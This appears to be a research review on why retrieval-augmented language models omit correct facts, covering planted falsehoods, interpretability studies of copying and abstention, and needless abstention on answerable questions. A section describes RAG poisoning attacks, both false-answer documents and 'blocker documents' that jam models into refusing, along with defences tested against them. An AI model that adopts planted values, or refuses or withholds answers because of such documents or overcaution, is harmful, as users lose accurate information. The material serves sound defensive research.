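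GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from 85.3% with clean passages to 53.9% with half of them falsified and 39.9% with all of them falsified. These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from repeating false values and how much from leaving out correct facts. The distinction also matters for the filter that Eletter and colleagues built to remove unreliable claims before the model writes. They note that the filter can be overcautious when sources are few or too similar, which gives "safer but less informative answers".

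### Where a fact is lost

A missing fact may never have reached the model, or the model may have read it and left it out of its answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, intervened at several stages to tell these cases apart. They used questions that a model had answered wrongly without documents. In half the runs, they put the wrong answer back into the conversation as the assistant's earlier guess, so the false value came from the model, not a planted document. Agents built on two small open models then searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The table covers 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.

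| Stage | Qwen3.5, no earlier guess | Qwen3.5, wrong guess | Nemotron, no earlier guess | Nemotron, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page with the answer appeared in ordinary search results | 44% | 44% | 42% | 31% |
| The agent opened a decisive page in ordinary search | 24% | 32% | 19% | 8% |
| The agent opened one when the researchers put an answer page first | 40% | 36% | 38% | 46% |
| The agent answered correctly with the decisive passage in its prompt | 92% | 84% | 46% | 35% |

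Most ordinary searches never listed the answer page. Even when an answer page was the top result, the agents opened a decisive page less than half the time, so better search results would not have solved the whole problem. In a separate test with 100 questions, the researchers raised the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of answer documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

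Models can also lose facts they have received. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 293 claims in a test without planted falsehoods. In one condition, the search covered only passages that human annotators had linked to the claims. The model received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system made 62 errors on those claims, including 56 in which the model had complete evidence but the final verdict was wrong.

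The most frequent error was an unneeded abstention. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and for 33 of these the evidence was complete. In 15 of the 33, the model itself abstained, often apparently because it required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the model did not count this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. In the other 18, the model reached a verdict, but the surrounding software replaced it with an abstention. One rule required an extra review of claims that reported somebody's words. The phrase "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this rule because the software read "states" as a verb.

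Ten models were given the same evidence, and each abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite answer. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete, so some abstentions may have been justified.

When the search covered all of Wikipedia, the model received complete evidence for 109 of 128 Wikipedia claims, down from 127. An agent that chose its own searches found complete evidence for 98 of them but kept all of it for the final judgement in only 85. A count of retrieved documents would not show the loss in the other 13.

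A model can work out the right answer and fail to state it. The Qwen model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The software detected the inconsistency and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The same thing happened with four other claims.

In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage already in its prompt, Nemotron instead kept searching up to its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer. The final output alone doesn't show whether it had worked out the answer in those runs, but its reasoning might. Of the 26 usable answers it gave in this condition, 21 were correct.

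A fact-checking model has to return a verdict, so when it loses the correct fact, it often abstains. A model writing a report could leave out the same fact without any visible sign. These fact-checking studies therefore help show where facts are lost, but they don't measure how often each loss would become an omission in a long answer.

### What might cause omission

Four things could plausibly cause a long answer to omit the correct fact: pressure to summarise, the fact's position in a long text, caution about a disputed point, and conflict between documents. Experiments with planted falsehoods have tested position, cautious instructions and conflict, but they measured whether models repeated the false value or assessed short answers, not whether a report omitted a true fact. The evidence on pressure to summarise comes from omissions where no falsehood was planted and from comparisons between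 systems that differ in several ways.

#### Summarising pressure

A three-paragraph report has to leave something out, and the microphone answer shows that a model may leave out the most important point. Neither that study nor the ConflictScore test varied the length limit, so neither shows whether a longer answer would have kept the fact.

The deep-research experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests indirectly how a long report might lose a correct fact. DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to the component that writes the report, while WebThinker condenses them into notes and drafts the report section by section. When the false documents were present from the start, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 53.3% of reports and WebThinker in 27.7%. WebThinker lost this advantage when the false documents were introduced just before writing. The researchers suggest that repeated condensing may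 discard misleading evidence. Condensing could discard true evidence just as easily, but the experiment did not measure that.

#### Position

Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research in which models got worse at answering questions about scientific papers as the text grew longer and the relevant information changed position. Models might therefore be more likely to miss a date near the middle of a long prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the position of the false documents in the search results hardly affected how often models adopted the false claims, which stayed between 64.5% and 66.2%. But the researchers did not move a true document, so position could still affect whether models leave out the correct fact.

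Pavlíček and colleagues' data include a small test of passage order, without planted falsehoods. For 99 of 100 claims from real-world fact-checks, two versions of the system gave the model the same passages, though in a different order for 31 of those claims. Accuracy was 65% in one version and 61% in the other. But the model changed 20 of 293 verdicts when the researchers repeated identical requests, so the difference may be noise. The prompts held at most eight passages, too few to test the effect of a very long context.

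#### Caution about a disputed point

A careful writer may leave out a date on which sources conflict, and some prompts explicitly call for this. The verification prompt that reduced adoption in DeerFlow included an instruction to "qualify or omit" claims that rested only on weak, outdated or conflicting evidence, so a system that found both pool documents could reasonably drop the opening date. Zhu and colleagues did not count how often a true fact disappeared along with the false one, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from answers that omitted both.

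Whether an answer should be cautious depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) propose in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that a good answer should present both sides of a genuine disagreement, prefer recent information when older sources are out of date, and disregard a source that is wrong. By that standard, an answer that leaves out the false date, 21 March, still fails if it also leaves out the correct one, 14 March. Their benchmark has too few questions involving misinformation (5 of 458) to measure how often models make that mistake.

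Pagadala and colleagues found more direct evidence that a challenge can make a model withhold a true answer. In a part of their study without search tools, they gave OpenAI's gpt-oss passages that contained the right answer and added a message from a user who was certain of a wrong one. Of 468 questions gpt-oss had answered correctly from the same passages without this message, it now abstained on 34 and adopted the user's answer on 19. Under the same pressure, Nemotron adopted the wrong answer on 166 of 383.

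The two models therefore failed in different ways when a user disputed the answer. But the user had also asked for confirmation, so some of gpt-oss's abstentions may have been refusals to confirm a false statement. An abstention in a short answer is also only weak evidence of what a model would do in a report.

#### Conflict itself

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether a planted falsehood changes how an agent gathers true evidence. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names that supplier as the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificates, schedules and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. In the second condition, the researchers add one false trade review that explicitly names a different supplier.

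With that document present, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. Three other models that had done well without it fell to between 1% and 26%. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, with or without the document. But when the document was present, it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

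Incomplete evidence explains much of the drop in correct answers. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. In eight of the nine tasks it missed, it repeated the false value. Conflicting documents can thus make a model miss the right answer even when it has all the evidence, but accuracy fell far more when the model also had to find the evidence and decide when to stop.

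The searches may be shorter because an agent stops early whenever a document states an answer directly, even a true one, and not because the documents conflict. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare search lengths after adding a true document that states the answer directly, without adding a false one.

In *ArbGraph*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another way that conflicting evidence could cause omission. A model writes a long answer piece by piece, and its early claims influence what follows, so it may commit to one side before comparing the evidence. Their system compares the retrieved claims and removes the less credible ones before the model writes. They report that it improved factual recall on two long-answer benchmarks, which fits the idea that unresolved conflict displaces true facts. However, the system also filters out irrelevant claims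 and merges duplicates, and either step could make room for more facts in the answer.

Each DRNOISE task requires one answer, so the benchmark cannot measure how a planted falsehood affects the rest of a report. An agent that stops searching early could leave out every fact in the records it never reached, including undisputed facts.

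## What happens inside the model

A model that repeats 21 March and a model that replies "not enough information" both fail to use the council's notice, but different computations may produce the two failures. Behavioural tests give only indirect evidence of what those computations are. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also record its intermediate computations, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

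### Reading a model and changing it

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has an activation, a list of numbers (2,560 in one small Qwen model) that every layer updates. The attention heads in a layer move information between tokens, so a head can carry "21 March" from the forum post to a token near the end of the prompt. The feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time and hold many of the facts learned in training, such as which country a famous tower is in. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each possible next token.

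Researchers often look for a direction, a pattern of numbers that an activation can contain to a greater or lesser degree. The usual recipe subtracts one average from another:

direction = average activation for prompts with some property − average activation for prompts without it

A direction found this way is correlated with a behaviour, such as abstention, but may not cause it. Researchers test for causation with ablation and steering. Ablation removes part of the model's computation, such as one head's output or the part of every activation that lies along a direction. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations and check whether the behaviour becomes more common.

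Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 4 that distinguished prompts in which a source endorsed an answer from prompts without an endorsement. Removing it reduced the model's rate of agreement with wrong endorsements only from 58.7% to 55.8%, so the direction had little effect on how the model responded to them.

All these methods need the model's weights, so outside researchers can use them only on open models, not on the strongest commercial assistants. The models in the intervention studies below range from 117 million parameters (GPT-2) to 32 billion, and most are at the small end.

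### Copying the planted value

Attention lets a model copy text from its prompt, so it could plausibly explain why models adopt planted false values. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tests this by comparing Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead keep a running summary of the text that they update with each token. Both families were trained on the same data, and the study pairs models of similar size.

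The test covered 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia. For each, the researchers put a false version ("Sydney") into a text of 9 or 31 lines that otherwise contained unrelated true statements, then asked for the fact. The table gives the results for the 31-line texts.

| Pair, by parameters | Pythia repeats the falsehood | Mamba repeats it | Pythia gives the true answer | Mamba gives the true answer |
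|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% | 2.1% | 21.0% |
| 1.4 billion, both | 96.4% | 29.4% | 3.3% | 67.6% |
| 2.8 billion, both | 95.5% | 76.3% | 4.2% | 21.6% |

A fifth, smaller pair of models often failed to read the planted line, so its results provide little evidence. Four attention models from other families repeated the falsehood at least 98.8% of the time.

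When the text gave a true fact that the model had not known, the 790-million-parameter Mamba repeated it in all 14 cases and the largest Mamba in 7 of 8, so Mamba's advantage did not come simply from overlooking the text. The gap also remained on facts that both models in a pair knew, which suggests that it did not come from Mamba knowing more. On hard questions without any text, the two largest models each answered only 3 of 200 correctly.

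The architecture affects how often a model repeats a planted value, but the experiment doesn't show that attention is the reason. The two families differ in other ways, and Sadi and colleagues concede that Mamba may read a planted line less reliably when the line conflicts with a stored fact. The prompts also opened with worked examples that asked for answers from the text only, so a model that repeated "Sydney" was following instructions. The researchers compared only the models' outputs and didn't examine their activations.

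#### A push towards copying and a push towards recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed the activations of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that contained the same false word. For example, one sentence would state that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, "is located in the continent of Americas", and the other would mention the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. Only the first gives a location for the ridge. They averaged the difference in activations between paired sentences over 27 kinds of fact to get a direction, which they then added to or subtracted from the models' activations.

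Pushing a model towards copying took much less strength than pushing it towards recall. When the researchers applied the direction at strength 3, a model that had been ignoring a vague sentence began to copy from it. This worked at the subject of the question, the false word or the last token, and the output stayed fluent. Making a model drop a convincing false sentence and recall the fact took strength 30 and made the output noticeably less fluent. The researchers had to apply this push at the false word itself, and the last token was too late. The push reduced later attention to the false word and increased attention to the question's subject.

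"Easier" here refers to effort, not success rate. In Gemma 2, the push towards recall raised the share of true answers from almost none to as much as 66% on one set of questions, while the push towards copying succeeded in at most 34% of cases. The smallest model, OLMo 2, responded much less to both.

The prompt may account for some of the asymmetry. It instructed the models to copy the shortest exact answer if the context had one, to use their own knowledge otherwise, and never to say that they didn't know. This made copying the default, and Farahani and colleagues accept that the instruction may have affected their results. The prompt also ruled out abstention, so the study can't show whether a model that stops copying would abstain instead.

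#### Heads that change sides

Some researchers hoped to find which parts of a model make it give the remembered answer or the retrieved one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored every attention head by its importance for each answer and labelled the top 5% on each score "memory heads" and "context heads", respectively. If these labels were accurate, a developer could switch off the context heads to protect the model's own knowledge.

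The roles of context heads and memory heads don't hold very well across different kinds of conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared conflicts made by substituting one answer for another to more coherent conflicts. Half of the most influential context heads in the substitution conflicts acted as memory heads in the more coherent ones. Fouilhé and colleagues also note in their review of this work that the effect of combining several interventions is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

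*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what the attention heads that favour the true answer do. The prompts stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again, as in "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 continued with the true word in 4% of 10,000 cases. When the researchers multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by ten, the share rose to 53%.

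These heads apparently suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false. In a second test, the researchers put the true word in the first sentence and boosted the same heads. GPT-2's correct answers dropped below 70%, and Pythia, at 6.9 billion parameters, had a similar drop. Pythia also had two heads that favoured the false answer for some topics and the true answer for others. One favoured the falsehood when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language.

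That result is discouraging for the pool example because the model never learned the opening date and has to copy it from the retrieved text, whether it gives 14 March or 21 March. Anything that suppresses copying in general should suppress both dates. None of these experiments gave a model two documents with different values, so they don't show how a model selects which value to copy.

#### Text that switches recall off

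A false sentence can also interfere with the stored fact. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found this in models that accept both text and images. They gave the models a false sentence, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and asked about the tower either by name or with a picture. They used only facts the models could recall when there was no conflict.

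In three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, researchers stopped the tokens of the name from attending to the false sentence. All other routes stayed open, so the models could still use the sentence when producing an answer, but their preference shifted strongly towards the remembered fact. When the researchers repeated the test and restored the feed-forward outputs at those tokens to their values from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. So in a normal run, attention to the false sentence weakens the feed-forward blocks that would have supplied the fact, and this happens in the early layers.

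The model takes more layers to identify something from a picture than from its name, and the suppression comes too late. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave the remembered country for 2% of buildings identified by name and 83% of those shown in a picture. The 27-billion-parameter version had no such gap, so a finding in one model may not apply to larger models in the same family.

Retrieved text may weaken a model's recall even without contradicting what the model has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of cases after reading an unrelated passage.

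### Declining to answer

Models abstain for different reasons, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* examines whether those reasons share an internal signal. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one phrase:

- Ambiguous question: "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", paired with the same question about "the 2006 film".
- Unknown subject: who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, paired with who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.
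- Harmful request: a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, paired with one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The direction for each reason came from 64 pairs, and testing used 128 others. Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more on questions it could answer, and subtracting one made it abstain less on questions where it should have abstained. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect, so the result depends on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model.

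The three directions overlap slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.09 to 0.19, while a random direction would score within about 0.02 of zero. Subtracting one direction sometimes changed the model's responses to cases associated with another. When asked who played Susie Trenton, a character who is not in the film named in the question, Qwen3-4B gave an uncertain answer. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it gave the name of a made-up actress. However, subtracting the direction for ambiguity barely changed refusals of harmful requests.

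Even abstention, then, does not seem to depend on a single mechanism. The study did not include documents that lack an answer or contradict each other, which are the cases that matter most for retrieval. It also measured only whether the model abstained, not whether its remaining answers were right.

#### A late override

Models sometimes seem to abstain even when they could answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. Adding "Unknown" as a third option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Using an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" as the third option instead had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

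The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a share k of the answers came from real ability and the rest were coin flips, then

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could have worked out the answer in about a third of the cases in which they abstained.

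Ling and colleagues used a logit lens to find where the abstention arises in versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. This method applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there. When the prompt included the extra option, the probability of "Unknown" rose sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was by far the largest in the version trained on examples of following instructions. They conclude that the earlier layers preserve the correct answer and the later ones override it.

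The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The researchers say they did not read "True" or "False" out of the middle layers. They inferred that the right answer was there because the probability of "Unknown" had not yet risen and because the models could often answer once that option was removed. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether the right answer was there. When a model abstained, its reasoning pointed to the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and to the wrong one in 37.4%, which is close to an even split. The logit lens also reads the model's layers without intervening on them, and a word's probability should go up whenever a prompt offers that word as an option.

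Many retrieval prompts offer a similar option to abstain, such as replying "Not enough information". It is uncertain whether this causes the same needless abstentions. On questions with four choices, the extra option reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points.

#### Is declining separate from copying?

The evidence is consistent with separate mechanisms for copying and abstention, but no one has tested this directly. The steering studies of the two behaviours used different models, prompts and positions in the text. A direct test would put a planted value in the prompt, allow the model to abstain, and steer each behaviour in turn. The mechanisms would be largely separate if weakening the copying signal left abstention unchanged on prompts with no answer, and weakening the abstention signal left copying unchanged.

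They may also be linked. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default until features for familiar subjects suppress it. When those features are active by mistake, the model invents an answer. A planted passage might suppress the same circuit by making an unfamiliar subject look familiar. That would explain why a single false passage made the models in Setiawan's experiment answer questions on which they had almost always abstained. The model would then copy the false value, but only after a separate mechanism had removed its tendency to decline. This is a guess, because the finding, as summarised there, concerns what the model knows and not what it retrieves.

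### Deferring to a source

The label on a claim can change a model's answer, and Kumar and Chopra looked for the part of the activations that carries this effect. They added one of two notes to trivia questions, either "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". Both notes named the same wrong answer. The verified-source note overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. Neither note affected the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

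If a model simply gives way to anyone who sounds confident, both notes should work through the same signal. The researchers found one direction for the source note and one for the user's note, and removed each from the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. The table shows how much less often the models then gave the wrong answer, in percentage points.

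| Model | Direction removed | Change after the source note | Change after the user's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction or the source direction mainly affected agreement with the corresponding note. In OLMo 3.1, removing the user direction did not change deference to the source, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. The results for OLMo 2 were unclear because removing a direction for its general assistant persona had as large an effect as removing the source direction.

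The source and user directions are almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who, but they did not isolate the shared part. The result still shows that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two behaviours share a cause, since these nearly identical directions have different effects and the abstention directions influence one another even though they barely overlap.

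A second intervention supports the distinction between source and user. The researchers kept the prompt the same and shifted only the part of the activations that differed between the two kinds of speaker. Shifting it from source to user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in how strongly the models favoured the wrong answer. The reverse shift made the user's claim more persuasive. The researchers ran the test on 512 questions they had not used to choose the settings.

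This is the closest thing to internal evidence for a source-priority rule, because a signal about who made a claim changes whether the model adopts it. But the signal reflects how the claim is labelled, and nothing suggests that it tracks whether the source is trustworthy. Removing the source direction also reduced adoption by about 20 to 31 points when the endorsement appeared in a block formatted as a retrieved document. Kumar and Chopra made a related attempt to remove deference to authority but did not test whether models could still learn from correct sources afterwards, so a model treated this way might ignore reliable sources as well as unreliable ones.

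### Answers that give neither value

There is much less internal evidence on omission. The closest results come from short answers in which an intervention removed the false value without restoring the true one. Campregher and colleagues boosted the two heads in GPT-2 and separated out the prompts that gave no hint of the right answer, such as by including it in the subject's name. On the prompts without a hint, the model produced the true word in 23% of cases and neither word in 45%. When Farahani and colleagues steered at the question's subject or at the last token, copying fell but recall did not return. Suppressing the false value evidently doesn't guarantee the true one, so a fall in adoption may not mean a rise in correct answers.

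These failures are only loosely comparable to a report that leaves out the opening date. Campregher and colleagues looked only at the next token. When they boosted copy suppression in Pythia with the true answer in the prompt, many of the wrong tokens were "the" or "also", so a longer continuation might still have reached the right word. In the Mamba comparison, the scoring software classed 29% of the 370-million-parameter model's answers on the longer texts as giving neither value, but this group also included answers that named both. Paraselli and colleagues found that their interventions seldom produced unrelated answers.

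Niu and colleagues had suggested that a model's early claims influence what it writes next, and Sadi and colleagues tested a version of this in longer answers. They took 111 answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims, replaced that fact with the correct one, and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact did not have a detectably different effect. An early planted date could therefore alter the rest of a report. But the models answered without documents, and the researchers counted false claims, not true facts that the models left out.

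## Attacks and defences that move one failure and not another

Someone who plants a document can aim for a particular false answer or for no answer. A person who wants to spoil the opening of the Mill Lane pool, for example, might try to make assistants give a date a week late, or just stop them from giving the date. A defence that stops one of these attacks but not the other is evidence about whether adoption and abstention share a cause.

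### Planting a false answer or a refusal

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, introduced the refusal attack as "jamming" and called the planted text a "blocker document". Another group independently described a similar attack at about the same time. The attacker adds one document to the collection. The search retrieves it along with genuine documents that answer the question, and the model declines to answer. It may say that it lacks information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that it cannot give false or misleading information.

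A business might use such a document to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because it gives users no claim to check and models often decline for ordinary reasons. They also found that models with higher scores on existing safety measures were more vulnerable, which makes sense if the attack exploits a model's readiness to decline unsafe requests. Refusal attacks may not all work through the same mechanism, since different reasons for abstaining correspond to largely different directions inside a model.

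In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks aimed at causing false answers and attacks aimed at causing refusals on the same system. It retrieved five texts per question and answered with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. On Natural Questions, the seven false-answer attacks succeeded 78% of the time on average, and the three refusal attacks 77%. The rates may be similar partly by chance, because each kind of attack was tested on a different set of 100 questions.

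In most of these tests, planted texts took about four or more of the five places on average, so the success rates mostly describe falsehoods that little true evidence contradicted. When the researchers added five true texts per question to the collection, one attack produced the false answer 11% of the time, down from 62%, and correct answers rose from 27% to 65%. Answers that were neither correct nor the planted value rose from 11% to 24%, and from 13% to 36% on a set of Bing search questions. These answers could include abstentions, responses that name both values, and other errors, which the benchmark does not separate.

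After this change, the refusal attacks on Natural Questions succeeded at most 5% of the time, and at least 94% of the answers were correct. True texts therefore seemed to undo refusals more completely than they undid false answers, although the search also retrieved fewer of the blocker documents. Each added true text began with the question itself, which made it easy to find, so genuine documents would probably offer less protection.

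### The same defences against both attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. Rewording the question made almost no difference on Natural Questions, and neither did two filters that looked for unnatural wording or unusual vectors. The other four changed how the model used the texts:

- InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the texts lead to its answer, and to answer from its own knowledge if they are unhelpful or harmful.
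- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows, merge that with the retrieved texts and answer from the result.
- RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately. It then ranks the keywords in those answers and bases the final answer on the ranking.
- TrustRAG groups similar texts and removes those that look planted. The model answers from the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

The table shows average results on Natural Questions. "Neither" means an answer that was neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

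| Defence | False-answer attacks: succeeded | Correct | Neither | Refusal attacks: succeeded | Correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 8% | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2% | 79% | 18% |
| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 8% | 3% | 78% | 19% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 30% | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 25% | 1% | 75% | 24% |

InstructRAG reduced adoption of the false value by 28 percentage points and raised correct answers by 31, so on balance correct answers replaced the false ones. RobustRAG reduced adoption by 51 points but raised correct answers by only 29. The other 22 points were a rise in "neither", which for these attacks includes abstentions. TrustRAG reduced adoption by 74 points, while correct answers rose by 57 and "neither" by 17.

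#### What the attacks reveal about causes

Attackers can make a model refuse to answer by using documents that contain no rival answer, so not every abstention is a weaker form of adopting a planted value. The two failures could still share a cause. A model that relies too heavily on retrieved text might repeat a planted date, such as "21 March", after reading one document and decline to answer after reading another.

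The defences provide better evidence. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG almost eliminated the refusals but left about two-thirds of the false answers. Both defences use the model's own knowledge. A document with a planted value contains an answer that competes with that knowledge, but a blocker document doesn't. This may explain the difference even if the model relies equally on both kinds of document. The results therefore support the claim that the failures need different defences more strongly than the claim that they have different causes.

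Two of the attacks are more closely matched because both plant an explicit instruction, one to state the false answer and the other to refuse. RobustRAG reduced the success of the false-answer instruction from 94% to 28%, but that of the refusal instruction only from 85% to 53%. InstructRAG was more effective against the refusal instruction, reducing its success to 7% and that of the false-answer instruction to 41%. The same pattern appeared on all five of the original question sets, and a single weakness would not easily explain it. But RobustRAG reduced the success of the other two refusal attacks to 11%, so the pattern may depend on how the attacker words the document.

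#### The cost on true documents

Another attack in the benchmark failed on four question sets because the search retrieved none of its texts. Its results on those sets therefore show how the defences perform when every retrieved document is untouched. Without a defence, the system answered 98% of these questions correctly on average. With either InstructRAG or AstuteRAG, it answered about 93% correctly.

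With no planted text present, RobustRAG answered 81% of questions correctly and refused 16%. On Natural Questions, the search usually found only one text that supported the answer. When the model considered each text alone, it probably found no answer in the other four. The questions also contained a trigger word that sometimes encourages refusals, so RobustRAG may refuse ordinary questions less often.

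TrustRAG answered only 75% of questions correctly but refused fewer than 1%, so nearly all of its extra failures must have been wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often removed all five texts even when all were genuine, which left the model to answer from memory. On questions from the pool, the model would then have to guess.

Aggregation would not settle the pool question either. The council's notice gives one date and the forum post gives another, so answering from each separately produces a tie. Counting answers also gives the council's notice no extra weight for its authority, so someone could outvote it by posting the false date three times.

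### Weighing each claim by its credibility

Instead of accepting or rejecting whole documents, a system can assess the claims in them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, do this for questions that require several facts:

1. A language model splits each document into triples that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the pool / opens on / 21 March".
2. A model judges whether the subject and object are real and whether the stated relation between them is true. It then gives the triple a credibility score.
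3. When a question arrives, the system combines credibility with relevance to the question:

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

4. The system keeps the most reliable triples. A model adds them one at a time to chains of evidence until it judges that a chain can answer the question.
5. The model answers from the finished chains.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, controls how much relevance counts. Relevance changes as a chain grows, because the system searches for whatever the chain still lacks.

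Jiang and colleagues tested the method with one planted document per question. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the reference answer on three question sets. For ReliableRAG, it shows the version that did better with model-generated scores.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no planted document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
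| Ordinary RAG, one planted document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Excluding documents with low model-generated scores | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, model-generated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

ReliableRAG's performance depends heavily on the quality of its scores. With ideal scores, it did better with planted documents than ordinary RAG did without them. With scores from a model, it beat simply excluding suspect documents by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and by 4 to 7 points on the other two datasets. Some of the improvement comes from organising the evidence. When Jiang and colleagues removed the evaluation of triples, the system still scored 37.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 19.3% for ordinary RAG.

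An exact-match score does not show whether the remaining failures were adoptions, abstentions or other errors, so it is unclear what replaced the prevented adoptions. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) suggests that some may have become abstentions. Pham and Tran had a model check each supplied fact and deleted the facts it rejected. The checks were fairly accurate, but the deletions often removed a relation that the model needed, and it replied that it had insufficient information. The results were no better than deleting facts at random. In a long report, the same filtering might remove the opening date without any visible sign, but neither experiment tested long answers.

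The credibility score also depends on the evaluating model's knowledge. The model can detect a claim that credits a prize to the wrong scientist, but it has no basis for scoring 14 March higher than 21 March for a small-town pool. The formula does not include a claim's source, so a claim from the council gets no advantage over one from the forum.

### Steering between the document and memory

Some defences adjust the probability of each possible next token while the model writes. *When Context Misleads* describes one called intent-guided decoding. It runs the same model three ways: with the user's full prompt, with an instruction to follow a relevant extract from the documents, and without documents. It averages the no-documents result over three wordings of the question prompt to make that result more stable.

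In the first stage, the software compares a short answer from memory with one from the extract. It uses the answer from memory only if three conditions hold:

- The three memory-only versions mostly agree.
- Without documents, the model finds the answer from memory at least three times as likely as the one from the extract, after an adjustment for length.
- With the full prompt, the model does not favour the answer from the extract.

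In all other cases, the software adjusts the probability of each token v:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × [p_context(v) ÷ p_memory(v)]^λ

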